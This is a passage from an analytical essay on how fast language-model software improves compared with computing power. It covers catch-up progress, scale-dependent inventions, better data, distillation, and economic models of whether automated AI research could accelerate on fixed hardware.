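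The same thing happened in Scher's data at an index score of 45. Grok 3 reached it first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less compute. The line for that score falls 30,000-fold a year, while the line for a score of 50 falls only about twofold. In the comments on the post, a critic argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model caused the high average. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44-fold, with the median unchanged at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. The median is probably the better number here, since one inefficient model can move it much less than the average.

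Missing models can also bias the result. GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, but weaker models that used less training compute had probably passed some of them earlier. The estimated fall in compute therefore starts from too high a point.

Differences in software quality between developers can also bias these estimates. Ho and colleagues made software quality depend only on the date, so their formula assumes that a leading company and a university group have equally good software in the same year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can push the estimate in either direction. If developers with better software also use more data, the formula attributes some of the software's effect to data and understates software progress. If they instead use less data because they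 need less to stay ahead, the formula overstates it. In one simulation with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% under the first pattern and 93% under the second.

Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overstate the growth rate. Experiments that keep the software fixed suggest that extra data reduces error much faster than their formula implies (an exponent of 0.37 compared with 0.04). If selection explains the whole gap, the growth rate is about nine times too high, and threefold a year would become about 13% a year. Ho has called this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". However, Whitfill describes the ninefold figure as a first pass, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. A rate of 13% is also hard to reconcile with nanochat. Over seven years it would supply a factor of only 2.4, while the comparison with GPT-2 leaves a factor of about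 100 for software.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate of improvement was about 4-fold a year, close to the 3-fold estimates for training and for use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the three figures describe different things and so don't confirm one another. Amodei's figure includes running models more efficiently on the available hardware, and the essay says some of this is probably double-counted. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems in connecting them cut the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. Engineers who restore the 60% have achieved a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who measures compute growth by counting the operations performed in training has already included it.

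By the essay's own estimate, improvements to the core learning method since 2018, beyond the adoption of a well-tuned transformer, total less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. This excludes better data and most of what developers do after the initial training. It also excludes the growing advantage of scale-dependent improvements, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats as a large part of the measured gain.

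Benchmarks may also overstate software progress, because developers may train newer models to do well on popular tests. A newer model can then reach the same score as an older one with less compute without being as good at other work. The Artificial Analysis index also includes tasks that require using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023, so older models look weaker on it than they did on the tests of their day. Ho thinks the estimates need only a modest reduction, because some of the newer models' improvement carries over to other tasks.

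The data are poorest for post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on text, such as teaching it to follow instructions. Ho and colleagues excluded post-training. Scher's scores include the gains from it, but the compute figures generally leave out the compute it used. Scher believes that this was under a tenth of the compute used for initial training for most of the models in the data, with Grok 4 an exception. The omission matters more as developers use more compute for post-training. Anthropic has published an informal estimate of 3-fold a year for post-training progress, but according to Ho it gave no reasoning.

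### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's high figures refer to catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much software improvements add to the capability of the most advanced models. Catch-up progress is easier to observe, because measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well a leading developer would have done with the same compute and older methods.

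Scher gives several reasons why catching up could be faster. Developers who are behind can use distillation, and knowing that a capability is possible encourages them to pursue it. They may also learn how the first developer achieved it. On the other hand, if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, better software could save more compute there than it does for models that are catching up.

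*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* roughly estimates frontier progress for models released up to 2025. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, which is similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better software would have added about 0.3 units a year, or slightly more than half of the total. The plausible range for software is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so it could have contributed either more or less than compute.

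DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. Scher expected catch-up progress to let some model reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute within a year. The critic, who thought Scher was overstating progress, predicted a thirteenth. They roughly agreed about what the index would show, but disagreed more about how much of the measured progress would be real. The critic worried that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and often use more compute when answering questions.

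The catch-up rate matters for estimating how soon other groups can copy a capability. *The Closing Window* uses it to argue that a rule covering only large training runs would have to keep lowering its threshold, and might eventually become unworkable. Forecasts of when AI will first reach expert level depend on the frontier rate, and using Scher's 20-fold figure instead would probably make them too early.

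### The gain from reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually produce them by giving an existing language model additional training, so they are an example of how much this "post-training" can contribute. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models brought roughly a 10-fold efficiency gain on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. A model without this training would have needed about ten times the training compute to do as well on them.

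Ho and Berg considered the gain from reasoning models as large as the gain from the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), but they used tests of next-word prediction, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which offsets part of the compute saved in training.

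A 10-fold gain from one change also makes the yearly rate harder to project. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a straight-line forecast from September 2024 slightly underestimates progress over the following year, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A rate measured across that period includes the gain from reasoning, and a gain that large may not come every year.

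### Software's share at current rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year, slightly faster than the 4.4-fold average for notable AI models since 2010. The computation a dollar buys has grown only about 30% a year, according to an Epoch AI figure used in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

| | Growth per year | Time to double |
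|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 1.3× | 2.6 years |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Software, at the lower common estimate | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Software, at Ho's 2026 estimate | 10× | 3.6 months |

The logarithmic rule for sharing credit then gives:

- software at 3-fold a year: log 3 / log 15 = 41%
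- software at 10-fold a year: log 10 / log 50 = 59%

Software and compute contribute equally if software progress matches compute's 5-fold yearly growth. Ho's 80% interval for software progress is 2- to 50-fold a year, which puts software's contribution between 30% and 71%, so either could have contributed more.

Hardware progress in the strict sense, meaning more operations per dollar, accounts for much less of the recent progress in language models. A 5-fold increase in training compute is a 1.3-fold increase in operations per dollar multiplied by a 3.8-fold increase in spending on the training run. At the lower rate of software progress, cheaper computation accounts for about 10% of total progress, spending for 50% and software for 41%. At the higher rate, the shares are about 7%, 34% and 59%. Companies' total spending on compute has grown at a similar pace, increasing 4-fold a year at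 Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues concluded that compute had contributed more than software. Software's share of their totals is 42% under the same rule. In their Shapley analysis, that share was smaller for later models. Software supplied about 41% of the improvement from a simple neural network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, but only 7% of the improvement from an early transformer to GPT-3. They found no clear slowdown in software progress over the period, and thought software's share most likely fell because developers had increased compute even faster.

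Ho's 2026 estimate raises software's share to 59%, even though compute is now growing slightly faster than the fourfold a year that he and his colleagues assumed in 2024. The increase therefore comes entirely from a higher estimate of software progress. That estimate includes post-training, where the data are weakest.

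## How much software progress comes from better data or larger training runs?

Grace's results puzzled Robin Hanson because they showed hardware and algorithms improving at similar rates, though very different people make them. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that huge companies develop chips through their own coordinated research, whereas algorithms come from many small groups who copy one another and mostly work on their own special problems. He thought the obvious explanation was a common cause.

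One possible explanation was that hardware and algorithms are both digital, so people can reason about them formally, but many other digital technologies improve much more slowly. Another was that designers in both fields use better software tools, though those tools get little credit in the usual histories. The explanation that roughly matched what Hanson had heard about algorithm design was that better hardware drives progress in algorithms, because researchers always have plenty of decent ideas and faster machines let them try more. If so, algorithms that split work among many processors should keep improving along with parallel machines, while those that must run one step at a time should improve more slowly.

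Hanson later also suggested that researchers may already know of an algorithm that does better on large problems but is too cumbersome for their current machines, and adopt it once the hardware improves. In that case, more compute makes an existing invention more valuable, and someone measuring software progress could mistake the algorithm's adoption for a new invention.

In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho compares the language model GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. He estimates that software becomes ten times as efficient each year, which would imply about a millionfold gain between the two models, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho finds two explanations plausible and thinks both matter. Some inventions save more compute as training runs grow, and developers now have much better data.

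### Inventions that save more at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million adjustable values, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error.

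Most components made little difference. The largest gain among the transformer's parts was 1.87-fold, from moving normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range) ahead of each layer's main computation. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) gave a 1.17-fold gain. Changing the schedule for adjusting the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%. Gundlach's team also noticed that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than later papers that compare it with others.

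The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four components implies that a transformer resembling the 2017 original would need 3.4 times as much compute as the modern one. When the team reverted all four together, the older model needed only 1.33 times as much. They suggest that putting one old component into a modern design reduces efficiency more than using a full set of old components that work well together. The inventions they tested supplied less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated from other papers that the untested ones supplied less than another 10-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

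The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same text and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

error = 1.9 + A / Cᵅ

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the error no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the error. In the revised version of the paper, α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The 2017-style transformer, at 0.089, scales almost as well as the modern one.

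This difference explains why the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute grew. (The revision raises the 6.3 to 7.9.) Setting the two curves equal shows that the advantage grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and the removable part of the error on the vertical axis, both logarithmic, each design is a straight line that slopes down to the right. The horizontal distance between the lines at any level of error is the efficiency gain. The transformer's line is steeper, so this gain grows as compute increases and error falls.

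Suppose that nobody invents anything after 2017, but developers train larger transformers every year. Each new model is further down the transformers' steep line, where the gap to the LSTM's line is wider. A researcher who uses the LSTM as the reference will therefore report steady software progress, while one who uses the 2017 transformer will report none. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as the paper assumes, the rate measured against the LSTM is 60–75% a year, depending on which version of the fitted curves the researcher uses.

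The paper identifies one other large improvement that depends on scale, a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach's team used a published formula, without training new models, to calculate that the 2022 rule reduces the compute needed nearly 10-fold at the scale of the leading models of 2025. The 2020 rule was wrong partly because it was based on small experiments, which fits Hanson's idea that researchers need larger machines to find better methods.

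Together these changes account for most of the paper's total. Between 2017 and 2025, it estimates a 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM at the compute of the leading models:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 rule | 846× |
| 2020 rule to 2022 rule | nearly 10× |
| Everything else counted | about 2.6× |

By the logarithmic rule, the two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the gain. For 2012 to 2023, the period Ho and colleagues studied, the first version of the paper gives a total gain of 6,930-fold, within about a factor of three of their 22,000-fold figure.

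Only part of the 91% required larger training runs, because switching to the transformer would have helped at a fixed scale too. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the paper's original figures to separate the progress that depended on growth in compute from the progress that didn't. If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale 155 is about half of 21,400, so about half of the measured progress depended on growth in compute. Most of the progress that didn't came from the switch to the transformer.

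At the lower common estimate of software progress, software supplies 41% of the recent growth in effective compute. If half of that needed larger training runs, software would have supplied only about 20% without them. The other half of software's contribution needed both the new design and the larger runs.

### Extrapolating across five orders of magnitude

Gundlach's team could not test these gains at the scale where they matter most. They trained transformers with up to about 10¹⁸ operations and LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷, while the 21,400-fold figure is for 2 × 10²³ operations. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the gains' dependence on scale might itself change at larger scales.

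Over such a distance, a small error in the slopes produces a large error in the estimated gain. The revised paper puts the total gain for 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger, while keeping the curves fixed to the errors measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so their large share is much more certain than the size of the total.

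Tuning adds uncertainty that this test does not cover. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach's team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Older LSTM recipes included dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training. When the team removed it, one model's error fell from 6.5 to 5.9. By the team's fitted curve, an LSTM would need about eight times as much compute to get the same improvement, a larger factor than the transformer's whole advantage at the smallest scale. If LSTMs need different settings at each size, better tuning could also change the slope.

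The 846-fold figure also depends on the choice of LSTM. The paper chose a plain version that researchers could have used in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) tested a recent redesign and found that it reaches a lower error than a transformer for the same compute. The 846-fold figure therefore describes how far the old design would have fallen behind at a scale where nobody would have used it. If the transformer had never appeared, researchers would probably have improved the LSTM, and the gap would have been smaller.

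The extrapolation could also understate how much software progress depends on scale. The paper counts mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each piece of text, as a constant 2-fold improvement. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted scaling curves to such models and found that their advantage grows with compute. For one configuration, the fit predicts a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² operations. According to Forethought, another study estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but both suggest that the paper was wrong to treat the gain as constant.

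### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on web pages with little filtering. They now select pages much more carefully, add synthetic data (text that models generate for training), and pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers. They also build reinforcement-learning environments, such as a working copy of Airbnb's website, where a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success.

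Millidge's main example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to what the benchmarks test. He suspects Llama 2 knows more about things nobody measures, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. He also notes that two suppliers of labelled data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and that most of it, as far as he could tell, came from large AI developers.

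These examples show that developers value better data, but they don't measure how much compute it saves. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence. To get some, he suggests using the same compute to train an old design and a new one on both old and new data.

Dwarkesh's *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of that experiment. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained filter to choose text. The researchers trained a model with every combination of recipe and collection and scored it on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvement in data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute,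 and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. By the logarithmic rule, data gets about two-thirds of the credit.

The two gains overlap, however. If they multiplied, the newest recipe with the newest data would be about 44 times as efficient as the oldest recipe with the oldest data. The measured gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As with the components of the transformer, the combined gain is smaller than the separate gains suggest.

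The choice of benchmark also affects the split. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code and court opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. Its variety probably helped little on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and programming tests might have ranked the collections differently. The experiment also doesn't measure how model recipes help make large training runs possible. Many improvements keep a long run from failing or reduce the memory it needs, and neither benefit reduces the number of operations needed in a small run.

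Part of the 100-fold software gain from GPT-2 to nanochat probably came from data too, since nanochat learned from a collection of educational text.

### Why filtering helps less at large scale

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gives a more serious reason not to apply the two-thirds figure to the largest models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering web text still helps when compute is plentiful. They made five filtered versions of a sample of about 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The strictest version kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time, often repeating the same text many times.

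The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Large models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "Paris" and "France" close together, and a large enough model can apparently learn from that.

A filter discards text, so a long training run has to repeat what remains, and a model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found this in models trained on captioned images. Keeping only the best 10–20% of the data worked best in short runs, but looser filters did better as runs grew longer, up to 20 times the length.

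Filtering may remain useful for language models for some time. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples and one common filter, then extrapolated to a collection of 240 trillion tokens. They predict that unfiltered text could become the better choice at about 10³⁰ operations, though this is another long extrapolation from small experiments. That threshold is ten thousand times the 10²⁶ operations that Forethought gives for the largest current runs, and reaching it would take nearly six years at fivefold growth a year. The gain from filtering appears to shrink as compute grows, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ operations probably overstates filtering's share of software progress at the frontier.

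None of these experiments covers synthetic data, expert-written examples or reinforcement-learning environments, which make up much of Millidge's case. The collections in Dwarkesh's comparison are mostly different selections from Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a selection from a fixed stock of text. The experiment doesn't show whether synthetic data can enlarge that stock without making models worse.

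### Compute that distillation hides

Distillation gives some of the largest apparent gains from data. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, researchers trained a small model, DistilBERT, to imitate Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% as much training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if you count only the compute used to train DistilBERT and leave out BERT's.

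If training BERT took 100 units of compute, distilling it into DistilBERT took another 3, for a total of 103, and DistilBERT was slightly worse than BERT. Training databases usually list each model's compute separately, so DistilBERT's entry omits BERT's 100 units. The same thing happens when a large model writes synthetic data for a small one.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that ordinary training always takes less compute than distillation to produce a small model of a given quality, if the compute used to train the larger model is counted. If the larger model already exists, distillation often takes less. Developers can also spread the compute used to train one large model over many small ones. Because distillation needs a larger model to copy, it should raise estimates of catch-up progress much more than estimates of frontier progress, though Ho thinks some leading models may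 also get part of their ability from distillation.

Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the fast estimates. Some studies still found very rapid progress after trying to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data. Ho isn't convinced that either better data or scale-dependent inventions can account for the full rate of progress.

### Different explanations for different measurements

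The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different measurements. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate and Gundlach's experiments both use the error in predicting the next word. Better mathematics questions in the training data may barely improve a model's predictions of ordinary web text, so this measure probably misses much of the benefit that Millidge describes, while benchmark scores include it.

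Gundlach's original total works out to 2.23-fold a year, not far below the threefold that Ho and colleagues found with the same kind of measure. Ho's tenfold estimate also covers benchmarks and post-training. Better data could account for much of the difference, but nobody has measured its contribution at the scale of the leading models. Ho also observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That is hard to explain with scale-dependent inventions, which need larger training runs to deliver larger gains.

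Data and compute may also depend on each other. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds learns little. Millidge notes that the method started to work partly because language models had become good enough to succeed sometimes. Forethought cites research in which small models level off at much lower performance than large ones under this kind of training, and thinks the gains from it probably grow with scale. Gundlach's team measured how the transformer's gains change with compute, but no study has yet done the same for reinforcement learning. If its gains do grow with scale, some of the progress that seems to come from better data would also have required larger training runs.

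### Sutton and Brooks

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year in "A Better Lesson" that successful AI systems still relied heavily on human ingenuity, which had shifted to tasks such as designing the networks and preparing their data.

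Mohri and colleagues apply Sutton's lesson to data filters, which reflect people's judgement about what a model should read and lose their advantage when compute is plentiful. The transformer is some evidence for both Sutton's view and Brooks's. People designed it, as Brooks would emphasise, but its measured advantage over the LSTM is modest in small runs and comes mostly from the growth in compute.

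Expert-written answers and hand-built environments are better evidence for Brooks. Millidge compares them to earlier expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. Developers still need so much of this work that he became somewhat more doubtful that human-level AI is close. Sutton's argument implies that this work should eventually become less valuable, as filtering seems to. The experiments so far cannot test that, because they use only small training runs and exclude this kind of data.

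## Could software keep improving if computing power stopped growing?

Some models have matched or beaten others despite much smaller training runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama's took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson credits the saving to better algorithms, including a mixture-of-experts design and arithmetic on less precise numbers. Chips do that kind of arithmetic faster, so the 11-fold saving in chip-hours probably reflects a smaller saving in operations. Some of the gap may also reflect choices that Meta could have made differently at the time.

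GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are easier to compare because OpenAI made both. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI started with a smaller model and did more post-training. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 by about as much as the best models usually improve in a year. That improvement therefore didn't need a larger training run, although the compute for post-training grew. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute again.

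Neither case shows what the companies could have achieved with a fixed stock of chips, because the figures leave out the compute they used to find the better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. It cites similar estimates for Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's total spending on compute has also kept growing.

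### Returns to software research

Forecasters have therefore turned to a thought experiment that builds on Shulman and Sandberg's question about what follows if software is the limit. In it, AI systems take over all AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to outweigh this difficulty, progress keeps accelerating, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

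Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up.

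The general version uses a number r, the returns to software research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency is multiplied by 2^r. Doubling efficiency therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much cumulative effort as before, and twice as many researchers are available to supply it. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is:

2^(1/r) / 2

This equals 1 when r is 1, so efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

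Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so five of them take about ten months and raise efficiency 32-fold. Progress could therefore be very fast in the first year even while it is slowing down. If r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 81 days. Physical limits would stop progress before then, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

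Researchers can estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, mostly from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT solving | 3.5 |
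| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a later estimate of 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

The estimate of r for algorithms in general is the least well supported. Eth and Davidson took Sherry and Thompson's median improvement of 28% a year and divided it by 7%, roughly the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. But that median is for problems with a billion items; for problems with a thousand items it is 6%, and the same division gives an r just below 1.

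The estimate for image recognition uses the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. It also measures training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on how efficiently the finished model runs. Eth and Davidson then used their judgement to raise their overall estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements such as post-training that add to the gains from better training algorithms, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities. Their best guess after these adjustments was 1 to 4.

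Compute was growing throughout this history, so researchers could run more and larger experiments each year. Eth and Davidson accept that some of the progress they attribute to research effort may have come from the extra compute. For a world with fixed hardware, they lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, which allows for either acceleration or a slowdown.

The rate of software progress is so uncertain that it alone could change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. Ho's estimate that software improves tenfold each year, with the same growth in research inputs, makes r 2.1. In a 2025 article listed by Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill concluded that the debate relies on less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments were the best way to improve the data.

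### The compute bottleneck

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that AI research is experimental. However many AI researchers a company runs, they have to test their ideas, and the tests take compute. Economists have a standard formula for a process with two inputs that only partly replace each other:

Y = [a K^p + (1 − a) L^p]^(1/p)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and a sets the weight of each input. The number p measures how well one input can replace the other. When p is below zero, a shortage of either input limits the pace of progress.

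Take K = 1, a = 0.5 and p = −0.2, and let research labour grow without limit. L^(−0.2) is 1 divided by the fifth root of L, which shrinks towards zero, so only the compute term is left:

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

Even unlimited labour would therefore make progress at most 32 times as fast. The table shows the pace for different amounts of labour and values of *p*, with compute and *a* unchanged.

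| Research labour | p = −0.4 | p = −0.2 | p = −0.1 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no limit |

To argue the sceptical case, Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to p = −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, it could never go six times as fast on today's chips. A software intelligence explosion would also die out, because ideas would keep getting harder to find after research effort stopped growing.

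Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author on the returns paper, answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks estimates from the rest of the economy, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15, are a poor guide because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one.

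Estimates over longer periods tend to put p closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could reorganise this way in days or weeks. They might design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or work on improvements that need little compute, such as better software for tool use.

His most important reply is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only because it lets researchers run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of researchers, even though the number of chips stays the same.

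A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that better software doesn't let researchers run more of them. Davidson points out that the world's supply of AI compute has grown more slowly than the largest training runs, so researchers can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

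Josephson thinks this overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. A test on a few hundred modern chips is small next to the training of GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years earlier. The history Davidson relies on shows that researchers can make progress with experiments that are small relative to the largest models, but not that they could do so if their experiments stopped growing in absolute size, as they eventually would with fixed hardware.

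Davidson settles on a p between −0.2 and 0. He says values in this range make little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but judging by the table, they matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast if p is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if p is 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. He chose this range of p partly because he thinks a ceiling below tenfold is implausible. That view is informed by conversations with AI researchers, but a sceptic need not share it.

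### Estimates from laboratories' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace such judgements with data from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of headcounts, wages, compute and chip rental prices from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per researcher.

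They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − p). An elasticity above 1 means extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, and one below 1 means the shortage eventually limits progress. Davidson's lower value for p, −0.2, corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when compute became 1% cheaper relative to wages, the companies used about 2.6% more of it per researcher. This suggests that compute would not be a bottleneck. They then assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Compute got cheaper, but those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers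 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Under the first estimate, whether a software intelligence explosion could happen depends on r. Under the second, it could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute in every company and every year. That makes the number of large experiments each company could run constant by assumption, so the second estimate is weak evidence of how companies trade experiments against researchers. The later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments in 2024 implies a ratio of research to training compute of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results,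 but a change in the ratio over the years would.

### Discoveries that need larger training runs

Some software improvements yield larger gains in larger training runs. On fixed hardware, those gains would stop growing, even with enough experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when training compute is large enough to exploit them. In that case, capability stops at a fixed level, whatever the AI researchers discover.

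Josephson's team tested several improvements on a model of 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of GPT-2. Three that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Josephson estimates from the literature that perhaps 99% of the total gain has come from improvements that need large amounts of compute. That share is probably too high, because it includes the whole benefit of the transformer. The transformer already had a sixfold advantage in very small training runs in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

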